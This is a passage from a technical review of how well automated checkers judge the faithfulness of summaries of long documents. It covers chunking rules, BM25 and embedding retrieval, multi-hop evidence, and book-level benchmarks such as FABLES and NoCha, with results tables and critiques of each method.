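| Meetings (QMSum) | 90 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| Government reports | 147 | 61.6 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Medical articles | 40 | 80.1 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 54.4 |
| Scientific preprints | 146 | 57.6 | 55.6 | 56.2 | 52.1 |
| Short stories | 40 | 76.7 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
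| Chemistry articles | 90 | 63.4 | 60.6 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Differing news reports (DiverseSumm) | 377 | 57.4 | 53.0 | 56.6 | 50.3 |
| Average | | 64.1 | 63.3 | 59.9 | 57.8 |

Reading the whole source gained only 0.8 percentage points over the highest-score rule. Wan and colleagues recommend the rule, partly because GPT-4o's accuracy on the whole source changed when they reordered the documents. *MiniCheck* also did best with the highest score, at 61.4%, compared with 58.3% for the mean and 57.0% for the lowest. The small model Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. With its sentence verdicts averaged, as in the results above, the highest-score rule came last at 55.0%, behind the whole source at 57.0% and the mean at 58.7%.

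The simplest explanation is that one document or section was enough to judge most of these summary sentences. That is plausible, and it counts against treating non-local evidence as the main reason checkers fail on long documents. But the comparison has several problems that the average does not show.

The meetings, government reports and short stories are not divided into documents, so the three combining rules give identical results on them. Yet those results differ from the whole-source results by up to 3.9 points, so something other than the combining rule must affect the scores. On the five collections that were divided, the averages are 62.1% for the whole source, 61.0% for the highest score, 55.5% for the mean and 52.2% for the lowest.

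Among those five, reading the whole source scored higher on every collection except MultiNews, by 2.0 to 4.4 points. MultiNews has the shortest sources, at 767 words on average, and GPT-4o did little better than guessing when it read them whole. Without MultiNews, the advantage is 3.3 points. The largest gain was on DiverseSumm, where summaries combine ten news articles with diverse or conflicting information, so non-local evidence is especially likely. This gain fits the argument against the highest-score rule, but both scores on DiverseSumm are below 60%.

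The samples are also small. If a collection has 20 faithful and 20 unfaithful summaries, one changed verdict moves balanced accuracy by 2.5 points. Most of the differences in the table could therefore come from a few summaries.

The most serious gap is that the human labels do not show how much of the source each claim requires. Let *q* be the share of claims with non-local evidence, *d* the number of points that reading everything gains on those claims, and *e* the number of points it loses on the rest because the input is longer. The overall gain is then roughly:

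gain = *q* × *d* − (1 − *q*) × *e*

An average gain of 0.8 points could mean that 4% of claims are non-local, with a 20-point advantage on those and no loss elsewhere. It could also mean that 20% are non-local, with the same advantage partly cancelled by a 4-point loss on the others. We can't tell from the average which case holds, though the problem would be minor in the first and important in the second.

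A further experiment with different chunk sizes was inconclusive. On six of the collections, balanced accuracy was 59.6% with chunks of 1,024 tokens, 53.7% with 2,048, 49.6% with 4,096 and 51.0% with 8,192, compared with 59.4% for the whole source. Accuracy did not rise steadily with chunk size, as it should if separated evidence were the only difficulty, nor was it lowest for the whole source, as it should be if long inputs were the only difficulty. The figures are also hard to interpret because the results labelled GPT-4o for the natural document divisions match those reported elsewhere in the paper for Llama-3.1-8B.

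### Scoring sentences or whole summaries

How sentence verdicts are combined can matter more than how the source is read. Wan and colleagues averaged the verdicts in their main comparison. When they instead failed any summary with at least one unfaithful sentence, GPT-4o's whole-source score rose from 57.6% to 73.1% on the scientific preprints and fell from 52.2% to 38.1% on MultiNews. Both changes are larger than any difference in the table between the whole source and the highest-score rule.

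A yes-or-no label treats a summary with one unfaithful sentence out of fifteen the same as a summary in which all fifteen are unfaithful. Zhong and Litman compared this kind of label with the percentage of faithful sentences, using 11 checkers and four long-document benchmarks. They found that the percentage gives a fuller picture of a checker's ability, unless most sentences in the benchmark are unfaithful. The choice of label can also change which checker seems best. The rankings from the two kinds of label had a correlation of 0.99 on one benchmark but −0.09 on another, where a checker's rank under one label gave almost no indication of its rank under the other.

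The effect of splitting the source also depends on whether whole summaries or single sentences are scored. Zhong and Litman's earlier *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* divides a source by the structure of its argument and gives some sentence scores more weight than others. In the later study, they tested a 7-billion-parameter version of *MiniCheck* with the weighting alone and with the division added. They measured the chance that a faithful item scores higher than an unfaithful one, where 50% is guessing. On government reports and scientific preprints, adding the division raised this figure from 60.8% to 89.7% for whole summaries, but only from 78.6% to 81.6% for single sentences. On the other three benchmarks, it lowered the sentence figure by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Separating evidence that needs to be read together could explain those losses, though these benchmarks do not record scope either.

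Sentence scores also show how many false alarms a checker raises. In the UniSumEval benchmark, people judged 392 of 5,299 summary sentences unfaithful. AlignScore flagged 904 sentences but caught only about 39% of the unfaithful ones. FineSurE, which prompts a large language model, flagged 1,129 and caught about 73%. Roughly three-quarters or more of the sentences each checker flagged were faithful. The highest-score rule produces false alarms whenever a true claim needs two chunks. But FineSurE does not use that rule and raised even more false alarms, so non-local evidence is unlikely to be the main cause.

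The age of the summaries limits all these comparisons. Most summaries in Wan and colleagues' benchmark come from older models such as BART and PEGASUS, and only DiverseSumm includes summaries by GPT-4. Zhong and Litman found that errors have shifted from surface and grammatical mistakes to ones that require a deeper understanding of context. They measured how closely checkers' scores on UniSumEval followed human judgments, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 no relationship. AlignScore's correlation fell from 0.40 on the oldest group of summarisers to −0.04 on the group containing GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.54 to 0.02. The best checker, Gemini, reached only 0.14 on the newer group. Correlations tend to be low when most summaries are nearly faultless, so part of the fall may reflect better summaries. Even so, checkers that read the whole source did almost as badly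 on these summaries as those that read it in chunks.

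## Finding every passage a claim needs

A checker can avoid the highest-score rule by judging the claim against all the relevant passages at once. To reject "Revenue rose 30%", it would need page 3 of the annual report and the correction on page 88. Retrieval ranks the passages of a source by their apparent relevance to the claim and keeps the top few. The checker then has little to read, but it can't make up for a passage that retrieval left out.

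### Word overlap and embeddings

BM25 is the standard method of ranking passages by word overlap. As *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (2026) describes it, BM25 looks for exact matches with the words of the query and adjusts for passage length and word frequency. Each word that the claim shares with a passage adds to the passage's score:

contribution of a word = IDF × *f* × (*k* + 1) ÷ (*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L*))

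Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and *L* is the length of the passage divided by the average length. The constants *k* and *b* are usually about 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, short for inverse document frequency, gives more weight to rare words. If *n* of the source's *N* passages contain the word, a common version is:

IDF = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 0.5))

In a source of 100 pages, a word found on one page has a weight of 4.2, compared with 0.7 for a word found on 50 pages. Each repetition of a word on a page adds less than the one before, so on a page of average length, five occurrences count only 1.8 times as much as one.

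BM25 is fast and needs no training, and Karpinska and colleagues used it to select passages from novels. But it scores passages only on the words they share with the query. If the note on page 88 reads "The figure in section 4 should be 38 million", it shares no word with the claim "Revenue rose 30%", so it scores zero and ranks below every page that mentions revenue.

Embedding retrieval compares meanings instead. A model converts the claim and each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in *Where Did the Evidence Go?*). Training brings the vectors of related texts close together, so a passage about "turnover" can rank high for a claim about revenue. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

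similarity(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)

It equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Wording that has no bearing on the question also affects embeddings. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) took a long text and inserted a sentence saying that a character had been vegan for years. They measured the sentence's similarity to a question about who could not eat a certain dish. The similarity changed with the character's name. For most names, it also rose slightly when they removed the pronoun "he", although the meaning stayed the same. In a long source, small differences like these can move a passage far down the ranking.

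### The LongDocFACTScore procedure

Bishop and colleagues used embedding retrieval to extend short-text checkers to long documents. Their method, LongDocFACTScore, has five steps:

1. Split the source and the summary into sentences and compute an embedding for each.
2. For one summary sentence, take the *K* source sentences with the highest cosine similarity.
3. Add *w* neighbouring sentences on each side, which turns each retrieved sentence into a snippet of 2*w* + 1 sentences.
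4. Score the summary sentence against each snippet separately and keep the highest score.
5. Repeat this for every summary sentence and average the results.

With the recommended settings of *K* = 3 and *w* = 1, the method compares each summary sentence with at most nine source sentences. The biomedical articles in the study average 124 sentences. The method uses BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary sentence given the snippet. Processing 15 samples took 8 seconds, compared with about 125 seconds when the method scored a snippet around every source sentence.

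The method's scores correlated at 0.61 with the experts' judgments, against 0.44 for BARTScore alone, which had to cut off long sources. The number of snippets hardly mattered. The correlation was 0.605 with one snippet, 0.610 with three and 0.575 with a snippet for every sentence in the source.

These results seem to suggest that one well-chosen passage is usually enough, but they may miss cases where it isn't, because the two extracts that the experts saw for each summary sentence also came from a search by embedding similarity. If a sentence depended on a passage missing from those extracts, the experts and the checker would probably both have wrongly marked it unsupported.

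Bishop and colleagues also tested the method on LongEval, whose annotators considered the whole article. The correlation there was 0.29, only slightly above the 0.26 of ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs. LongEval has just 40 summaries, written by different models, so the difference in labeling may not explain the whole drop. Still, the lower figure is probably a better guide to how the method handles non-local evidence.

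LongDocFACTScore also keeps the highest-score rule, so it never combines its three snippets, even if together they contain a complete evidence set. Joining the snippets before scoring would solve that problem, but only if retrieval had found every passage in the set.

### One passage or all of them

Suppose a claim needs *m* passages and retrieval finds each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

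chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

chance of finding all = *p*ᵐ

| Chance of finding each passage | At least one of four | Both of two | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 81% | 66% |
| 70% | 99.2% | 49% | 24% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 25% | 6% |

If a claim needs four passages, a retriever that finds 90% of relevant passages will miss at least one of the four in about a third of cases. The more passages a claim needs, the more likely the retriever is to miss one, even though it is also more likely to find at least one.

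Retrieval is usually measured by recall, the average share of the needed passages that appear among the top results. Recall can be high even when many questions are missing a passage they need. *QueryFlow* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports both recall and how often the complete set was found, using four collections of questions that require several documents. ColBERTv2, a retriever that compares embeddings word by word, placed 71.2% of the needed documents in its top ten but found the complete set for only 46.9% of questions. The paper's own method, which adjusts its search as it follows connections between documents, raised these figures to 81.9% and 70.4%.

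The two measures can rank retrievers differently. On one collection, a rival system found a larger share of the needed documents than Huang and colleagues' method (64.4% against 61.6%) but completed fewer sets (31.1% against 37.8%). Larger sets were harder to complete. Huang and colleagues' method recovered every needed document for 70% of all questions but only 50% of those that needed four.

When a claim has several evidence sets, a checker can use any of them. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction and Robust Evidence Retrieval for Indian Knowledge Systems* (2026) therefore counts a search as successful if the top results contain any complete group of passages that answers the question. Its 34 composite and multi-hop questions have 401 such groups in total, 35 of which are single passages. Its main retrieval system still found a complete group in its top twenty results for only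 18 or 19 of the questions, depending on the embedding model.

### Links that the claim does not name

The calculation with independent probabilities is too optimistic for chains, because a search based on the claim alone can easily miss a passage whose link to the claim appears only in another passage.

*HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) presents about 26,000 claims that each require evidence from two to four Wikipedia articles. One claim is that the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART motor-racing season drives a Ford Fusion in the NASCAR Sprint Cup Series. The rookie, Patrick Carpentier, is listed in the article on the 1997 season, and his car is in the article on him. But Carpentier's name isn't in the claim, and a search for the claim's words could also turn up the article on Trevor Bayne, another NASCAR driver who raced a Ford Fusion.

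The researchers retrieved 100 articles for each claim with TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25. The results contained every necessary article for 80% of the two-article claims, 39% of the three-article claims and 15% of the four-article claims. If each article had the same independent chance of appearing, the two-article result would imply a chance of 89% per article, and the results would be 72% for three articles and 64% for four. The real results are far lower because annotators made the longer claims by replacing a name with a description taken from another article, which removed the most useful word for the search.

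Incomplete retrieval also led to wrong verdicts, but it didn't account for all of them. The study's checker was right on 73.7% of claims with the articles it retrieved and on 81.2% when the researchers supplied all the evidence. It scored 63.7% with no evidence, so it could guess many verdicts from the wording of the claims. The checker was a small model from 2020, and current models would probably make better use of complete evidence.

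A system can instead search again with each new name it finds. *Baleen* (2021), which searches up to four times and also uses a better retriever, found all four articles for 85% of the true claims that needed four.

### Any fact or all facts

Banerjee and colleagues measured the gap between finding some evidence and finding all of it in a collection of 609 news articles called MultiHop-RAG. Its 2,255 answerable questions each depend on two to four facts from different articles. The researchers cut the articles into 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens and ranked the chunks by embedding similarity to each question. The table shows how often the top chunks contained the annotated facts:

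| Chunks retrieved | At least one fact | All facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% |

For questions that require an inference across articles, the top ten chunks held all the facts only 8% of the time.

The researchers then gave the retrieved chunks to language models, using a pilot sample of 50 questions. This sample was somewhat easier, since the top ten chunks contained all the facts for 28% of questions and 49.6% of the individual facts. If each fact were retrieved independently at that rate, the top ten chunks would contain all the facts for 25% of questions with two facts and 6% of those with four. The observed 28% is higher, so retrieval tended to find or miss the facts for a question together. It took 200 chunks to include all the facts for 90% of the questions.

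Given ten retrieved chunks and told to cite evidence, GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. When the models read all the relevant articles in full, mixed with 20 irrelevant ones, they scored 86%, 82% and 78%. The comparison favours full reading, because the researchers made sure the right articles were included, whereas retrieval had to find them among all 609. Banerjee and colleagues warn against using the gap to judge which approach is better.

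The pilot also complicates the paper's title, because reading, or at least citing, is a bottleneck too. Given every relevant article, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly and cited all the necessary lines for only 28% of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 8%. With ten chunks, GPT-5 answered 60% of questions correctly, although those chunks contained complete evidence for only 28%. Some of these answers may have come from guesses, prior knowledge or passages that the annotators had not marked. A checker can likewise reach the right verdict without the evidence that justifies it.

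This experiment tested question answering, not summary checking. A claim includes the answer that a question leaves out, which gives retrieval more words to match. But if that answer is wrong, the extra words may lead to the wrong passages. The questions also don't involve corrections like the one on page 88. Retrieval could miss such a correction, and the evidence would still look complete.

Smaller models benefit similarly from reading the full text. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), three models answered multi-hop questions from either the full text or passages selected by word overlap. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.549 with the full text and 0.378 with the selected passages, on a scale where 1 means every answer matches the correct one. The other two models' scores dropped by similar amounts.

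### How the search deepens with length

Banerjee and colleagues also tested how many chunks a system must retrieve as the source gets longer. They planted sentences in books of 10,000 to 1 million characters and treated each line of a book as a chunk. A one-hop question, such as which character can't eat fish-based meals, depends on a planted line about a character who is vegan. A two-hop question, such as which character can't eat brandade, also depends on a second planted line, about brandade being made with salted cod.

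| Length in characters | Lines in the book | Lines needed, one-hop | Lines needed, two-hop | Two-hop share of the book's lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 66 | 2 | 10 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 584 | 10 | 92 | 16% |
| 500,000 | 2,852 | 48 | 444 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,730 | 96 | 890 | 16% |

Each figure is the smallest number of top-ranked lines that contained all the evidence in every test case, averaged over three books. The hardest case therefore determines the result, and a typical question would need fewer lines.

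The share in the last column hardly changes with length. In the hardest case, the lowest-ranked piece of evidence came above about 84% of the book's lines in both short and long books, so a book twice as long puts about twice as many irrelevant lines ahead of it. Retrieving ten lines was enough at 10,000 characters, but at a million it took 890 lines, which contained about 202,000 characters, a fifth of the book.

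A better ranking method reduces the number of lines that must be retrieved. On one of the books at a million characters, two-hop questions needed 1,061 lines with BM25 and 920 with embeddings, but only 149 after a reranker reordered the embedding results. A reranker is a model that reads the question together with each candidate passage, which is slower than comparing stored vectors but more accurate. The reranker put the necessary line first at every length for one-hop questions, but the number of lines needed for two-hop questions still grew from 2 to 149 as the book became longer.

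Retrieval can also fail because a chunk has lost its context. In a separate test, the researchers asked 200 questions that identified a scientific paper by an author's name or a few words of its title, but the paper's paragraphs often contained neither. Adding the title to each paragraph before computing its embedding raised the share of questions for which the top ten results contained all the evidence from 43.5% to 61.0%. Similarly, adding section headings to the chunks of the annual report might help match the note on page 88 to a claim about revenue, even without that word in the note.

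### Wider snippets and broad claims

Mujahid and colleagues applied the LongDocFACTScore procedure to summaries, using six checkers and three collections: science-fiction stories, European human rights judgments, and answers to research questions based on several computer science papers. They varied the number of neighbouring sentences included on each side of a retrieved sentence from zero to two.

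Scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of checker and collection. On the legal summaries, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck's rose from 0.47 to 0.60. MiniCheck's score fell from 0.17 to 0.15 on the computer science answers.

A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. The study had no human judgments of faithfulness, and longer snippets could make false claims look better supported as well as true ones. Bishop and colleagues had tested similar settings against human labels and found correlations of 0.605 with no neighbours, 0.610 with one on each side and 0.595 with two. That comparison used only BARTScore, and its labels came from experts who saw only short extracts, but it gives no sign that wider snippets improve accuracy. Adding neighbours also can't combine evidence from distant pages, such as pages 3 and 88.

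Experts wrote the science-fiction summaries, so most of the sentences are probably faithful, but their average *MiniCheck* score was only 0.19 even with the widest snippets. At its usual threshold of 0.5, *MiniCheck* would have rejected most of them. Non-local evidence could explain the low scores, since a sentence in a story summary often condenses several scenes. Heavy paraphrase could also explain them, as could an embedding model that retrieved the wrong sentences.

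Mujahid and colleagues looked for a more direct link with dispersed evidence. For each summary sentence, they averaged its similarity to all *n* sentences of the source:

average similarity = (1 ÷ *n*) × [similarity(claim, sentence₁) + … + similarity(claim, sentenceₙ)]

The researchers reasoned that a claim resembling much of the source is likely to be general, with evidence spread over many places. Checkers gave such claims lower scores on the legal texts and, to a lesser degree, on the stories. But many checkers gave them higher scores on the computer science answers. The researchers suggest that several papers may have repeated the same point, which would make the claim easier to confirm.

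That explanation is plausible, but it shows that average similarity can reflect repetition as well as dispersion. The average is also a poor measure of how many passages a claim needs. Suppose a source has 400 sentences, and each has a similarity of 0.10 to a claim except those needed to check it, which have a similarity of 0.80. The average is 0.102 if the claim needs one sentence and 0.104 if it needs two from opposite ends of the source. A vague claim with a similarity of 0.30 to every sentence would have a much higher average, even if a single sentence settled it.

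Without human labels, it is also unclear whether the low scores were mistakes. Broad claims may be unfaithful more often than specific ones, in which case a checker should score them lower. Wording may also affect the scores. When GPT-4o paraphrased the legal summaries without being asked to change their meaning, AlignScore's ratings dropped sharply, so a broad claim might score badly just because its wording differs greatly from the judgment's. To separate these causes, researchers could have people mark the evidence set for each claim, then compare a checker's score on the retrieved snippets with its score on the complete set. If a faithful claim scored low on the snippets and high on the complete set, missing or separated evidence would be the likely cause.

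## What studies of claims about whole books found

A sentence about a novel can depend on scenes hundreds of pages apart, so summaries of novels should show how much non-local evidence matters. Studying these summaries is slow because checking one requires having read the book, which Karpinska and colleagues estimate takes at least eight to ten hours. Two studies from 2024 avoided this delay by finding people who had already read recent books.

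### Summaries judged by readers

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 readers and chose 26 books from those the readers had read. All but one were fiction, and they averaged 121,000 tokens. Nearly all came out in 2023 or later, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Five models summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They also explained their decisions and quoted evidence from the book, which they could search as they worked.

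The readers marked 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful, compared with 69% for the open-weight model Mixtral. Across all five models, they marked 8% of claims as unfaithful and 13% as partly supported. Only a few of the 130 summaries had no faults.

The researchers then examined 205 unfaithful claims, leaving out 42 for which the reader's explanation was unclear. They sorted the claims by the reasoning needed to reject them:

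| Reasoning | Share | Example of a claim | Why the reader rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 50.2% | Alex and Jack bond over shared experiences | Jack grew up rich, and what the book reveals about Alex suggests a very different life |
| Direct | 36.8% | Alex attends a gathering at Victor's house | The book places the gathering at Helen's house |
| Subjective | 7.2% | Forest is torn between protecting Iris and confronting his past | The reader saw no real effort to confront the past |
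| Outside information | 5.7% | *Wildfire* is the first book in its series | It is the second, but the book does not mention this |

### Indirect reasoning and distant evidence

In the first row, "indirect" refers to the number of steps in the reasoning. Two steps can rest on a single scene, so the row does not show that half of all errors involve non-local evidence. For example, one claim in this group is that a character named Dean stirs up tensions with a palace server. The reader objected that the encounter only showed another character being protective, so the argument seems to concern a single episode.

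The indirect group also includes claims that the reader rejected because nothing in the book supported them. In the study's second classification, which separates these claims, the book directly contradicted 50.5% of the unfaithful claims, indirectly contradicted 30.1% and gave no support for 19.4%. So only about three in ten unfaithful claims required the reader to combine pieces of evidence to find a contradiction, and the study did not record how far apart that evidence was.

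A reader has to check the whole book to know for certain that a claim is unsupported, because the support could be anywhere in it. The same is true of some claims about events, such as the claim in one summary that Patricia Liu confronts June for selling her daughter's manuscript, which never happens. The share of errors with non-local evidence could therefore be well below half or somewhat above it.

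Readers could cite no evidence for or against 107 of the 3,158 claims, and their comments describe what made evidence hard to cite. One found some claims so broad that "20 or 30 quotations" would have fitted. Another could tell immediately whether a claim about the scars of colonialism was right, but struggled to find a passage that proved it. A third said "an accurate citation would be the whole book" for claims about style and intent.

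These comments mostly concern themes and style, which account for few of the errors. Of the unfaithful claims, 38.6% were about the state of a character or relationship, 31.5% were about a particular event, and 11.2% were about a book's setting, structure or themes.

### Quotations, retrieved passages and the whole book

Kim and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the readers. To limit the cost, they used seven books of under 125,000 tokens and excluded claims that the readers had marked as partly supported or impossible to verify. That left 654 faithful claims and 69 unfaithful ones. GPT-4 Turbo judged each claim in four settings: with no evidence, with the reader's quotations, with five passages of up to 256 tokens each retrieved by BM25, and with the whole book. Claude 3 Opus judged the claims with the whole book only.

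The study reports an F1 score for each group of claims. Together the two scores determine how many claims the checker flagged. If it caught *a* of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged *b* of the 654 faithful ones, then:

F1 for unfaithful claims = 2*a* ÷ (69 + *a* + *b*)

F1 for faithful claims = 2 × (654 − *b*) ÷ (1,377 − *a* − *b*)

Solving for *a* and *b* gives the last three columns of this table. They are approximate because the published scores are rounded, and they hold only if each score covers all 723 claims.

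| Evidence | Checker | F1, unfaithful | F1, faithful | Unfaithful caught | Faithful flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.167 | 0.305 | 55 | 534 | 49% |
| Readers' quotations | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.259 | 0.675 | 57 | 315 | 67% |
| BM25 passages | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.249 | 0.779 | 41 | 219 | 63% |
| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.386 | 0.932 | 28 | 48 | 67% |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.582 | 0.955 | 41 | 31 | 77% |

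The best F1 on unfaithful claims was 0.58, which Kim and colleagues consider too low for a reliable checker. A checker that flagged every claim would score 0.17, so by this measure the quotations and the BM25 passages helped only a little.

When given quotations, GPT-4 Turbo caught twice as many unfaithful claims as it did with the whole book, but it also rejected nearly half of the faithful ones, and about 85% of the claims it rejected were faithful. With the whole book, it approved far more claims of both kinds. Its balanced accuracy was the same in both cases, so the whole book did not make it better overall at telling faithful claims from unfaithful ones.

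The choice of model mattered more than the choice of evidence. Replacing quotations with the whole book raised GPT-4 Turbo's F1 on unfaithful claims by 0.13, and replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus added another 0.20. The first gain is uncertain because it depends on GPT-4 Turbo's overall score of 0.386 with the whole book. When each summariser's claims were scored separately, GPT-4 Turbo got 0.44 on Mixtral's and 0.36 or less on those from each of the other four. These scores are hard to reconcile with 0.386 unless Mixtral's claims dominate the total.

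### Why the quotations were not enough

Quotations chosen by someone who knows the book can lack context that a model needs to check a claim. The quotations in *FABLES* averaged only 195 tokens, while the five BM25 passages could total 1,280. The quotations often used pronouns where the claims used names, so a model given "she refused" could not tell who had refused, whereas the reader who chose the quotation remembered the scene.

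Many quotations also covered just part of the argument. Only a little over half of the readers' explanations of unfaithful claims had a quotation for every part. Readers had nothing to quote when a claim had no support in the book.

The quotations therefore often left out necessary evidence, so their low score does not show that a model would fail with complete evidence or that distance was the main problem. A few more lines from the same page would often have supplied the missing name. Longer BM25 passages improved the results but were still worse than the whole book for detecting unfaithful claims. Kim and colleagues suggest that even long passages may lack the context that broad claims require.

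Some direct evidence suggests that connecting facts was hard for the models. Among the unfaithful claims that they wrongly approved, about 75% needed multi-hop reasoning, compared with 62.8% of all unfaithful claims in the seven books. With only 69 such claims, the difference amounts to a few claims. The researchers' analysis of Claude 3 Opus's mistakes also points to other causes. The largest group, 23.1%, involved information outside the story, and another 20.5% involved common-sense judgments. A further 12.8% involved confusion between characters, which often takes a deep understanding of the whole book to avoid.

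### Pairs of true and false claims

Karpinska and colleagues built a different test, NoCha, in which readers wrote the claims. It contains 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, 63 from 2023 or 2024 and four classics. Each pair has a true claim and a false one that differ in a single respect.

NoCha's website gives an example from the fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that the character Nusis, despite her skills, cannot work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she does work it out. She fails because the supposed key is actually a cure for poisoning.

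Readers were told to write claims that would be tricky for a model, and only about 30% of the pairs include a model-generated claim. NoCha's claims are therefore probably harder than those in a typical summary. The results show how well models handle difficult claims about books, but not how often such claims appear in summaries.

A model reads the whole book and judges one claim at a time. It gets credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right:

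pair accuracy = pairs with both verdicts correct ÷ pairs judged

Random guessing gives ½ × ½ = 25%, and a model that answers "true" every time gets 0%. This explains how all five open-weight models in the study could score below chance. The six commercial models did better:

| Model | True claims correct | False claims correct | Average of the two | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 75.9% | 76.7% | 55.8% |
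| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2% | 64.7% | 73.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 59.7% | 83.7% | 71.7% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 83.5% | 69.4% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2% | 78.8% | 68.0% | 40.2% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 51.7% | 78.1% | 64.9% | 34.2% |

The models did not all judge the same pairs, because some books were too long for some models and the Gemini models refused to process others. The six models ranked in the same order on the 354 pairs that all of them judged.

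The average column shows balanced accuracy, so GPT-4o's pair accuracy of 55.8% is less alarming than it looks. GPT-4o got both claims wrong in only 15 of its 617 pairs. It gave both claims the same verdict in another 258, so it missed the detail that distinguished them.

Human readers did far better. Karpinska and colleagues had new readers judge 152 claims about six of the books, and the readers' verdicts matched the original labels for 148 of them (97.4%). Because this figure counts single claims, it should be compared with GPT-4o's accuracy on single claims, 76.7%, not its accuracy on pairs.

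### Accuracy by scope

NoCha is unusual in recording how much text is needed to check a claim. Four annotators labelled 121 pairs of claims about eight books. They labelled a claim "sentence" if one or two consecutive sentences settled it, and "passage" if it took up to three or four paragraphs. The broadest label was for claims whose evidence was scattered through the text. Each pair received the broader of its two claims' labels.

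By this measure, 12.4% of the pairs needed a sentence, 39.7% a passage and 47.9% the whole book. The name "whole book" is slightly misleading, since two sentences in distant chapters would qualify, but the category corresponds closely to non-local evidence for a checker that reads a few paragraphs at a time. The whole-book share is a little lower for single claims, at 38.0% of the true ones and 47.1% of the false ones.

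The next table shows pair accuracy by scope. The first results column combines all six commercial models, each given the whole book. The other columns show GPT-4o given either the whole book or the top 5, 25 or 50 excerpts retrieved by BM25.

| Scope | Pairs | Six models, whole book | GPT-4o, whole book | 5 excerpts | 25 excerpts | 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 15 | 59.8% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
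| Passage | 48 | 47.6% | 64.7% | 22.9% | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| Whole book | 58 | 41.6% | 47.7% | 25.9% | 29.3% | 41.4% |

The models' combined scores fall as the evidence needed widens from a sentence to a passage to the whole book, as one would expect if non-local evidence makes claims harder to check. The total drop is 18 points, but most of it comes between sentence and passage. The pattern is much less regular for individual models. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did better on passages than on sentences, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 46.2% on sentences, 26.5% on passages and 45.5% on whole-book pairs.

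These results call for caution mainly because there are few pairs. Only 15 needed a single sentence, so each of those changes a model's score on that group by about 7 percentage points. The combined figures use 544 results, but these come from up to six models judging the same 121 pairs. An unusually hard pair can lower every model's score, so the 544 results carry less information than results from 544 separate pairs would. The combined sentence score also depends heavily on Gemini Pro 1.5, which got 12 of its 13 sentence pairs right. Without it, the score drops from 59.8% to 53.6%.

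Karpinska and colleagues allowed for the repetition with a statistical model in which some pairs are harder than others and some annotators write harder claims. The odds of a correct result were about three times as high for sentence pairs as for whole-book pairs. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). They found no detectable difference between passage pairs and whole-book pairs (p = 0.96). Scope explained only 3% of the variation in results, while scope, pairs and annotators together explained 36%.

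This only weakly supports the idea that distance itself causes the difficulty. If it did, claims with scattered evidence should be clearly harder to check than claims with evidence in a few adjacent paragraphs. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the clearest contrast is between claims that can be settled by one or two sentences and all other claims.

Scope is also confounded with implicitness. A claim that can be checked against one sentence usually concerns something the book states outright, while a claim that draws on several paragraphs or chapters is more likely to require an inference. Implicit facts could be hard for models wherever they occur, which would explain why passage pairs were almost as difficult as whole-book pairs. The annotators did not label implicitness, so the study can't separate its effect from that of scope.

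Genre mattered about as much as scope, also producing a range of about 18 points. Across all the pairs, the six models scored 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction, which includes fantasy and ghost stories. The researchers suggest that a model can rely on information from its training when the setting is realistic, but has to get the details of an invented world from the book.

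### What retrieval missed

With five excerpts retrieved by BM25, averaging 285 words each, GPT-4o got only about a quarter of the passage and whole-book pairs right, no better than guessing. Going from 25 excerpts to 50 raised the number of correct whole-book pairs from 17 to 24 out of 58, but added only one correct passage pair. This fits the idea that finding scattered evidence takes a deeper search.

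GPT-4o did better with 50 excerpts than with the whole book on sentence pairs, but 6 points worse on whole-book pairs and 19 points worse on passages. One possible reason for the loss on passages is that BM25 may return only part of a passage, and GPT-4o received the excerpts in order of rank instead of their order in the book. The two sets of pairs also differ, since 30 of the 121 came from books too long for GPT-4o to read in full.

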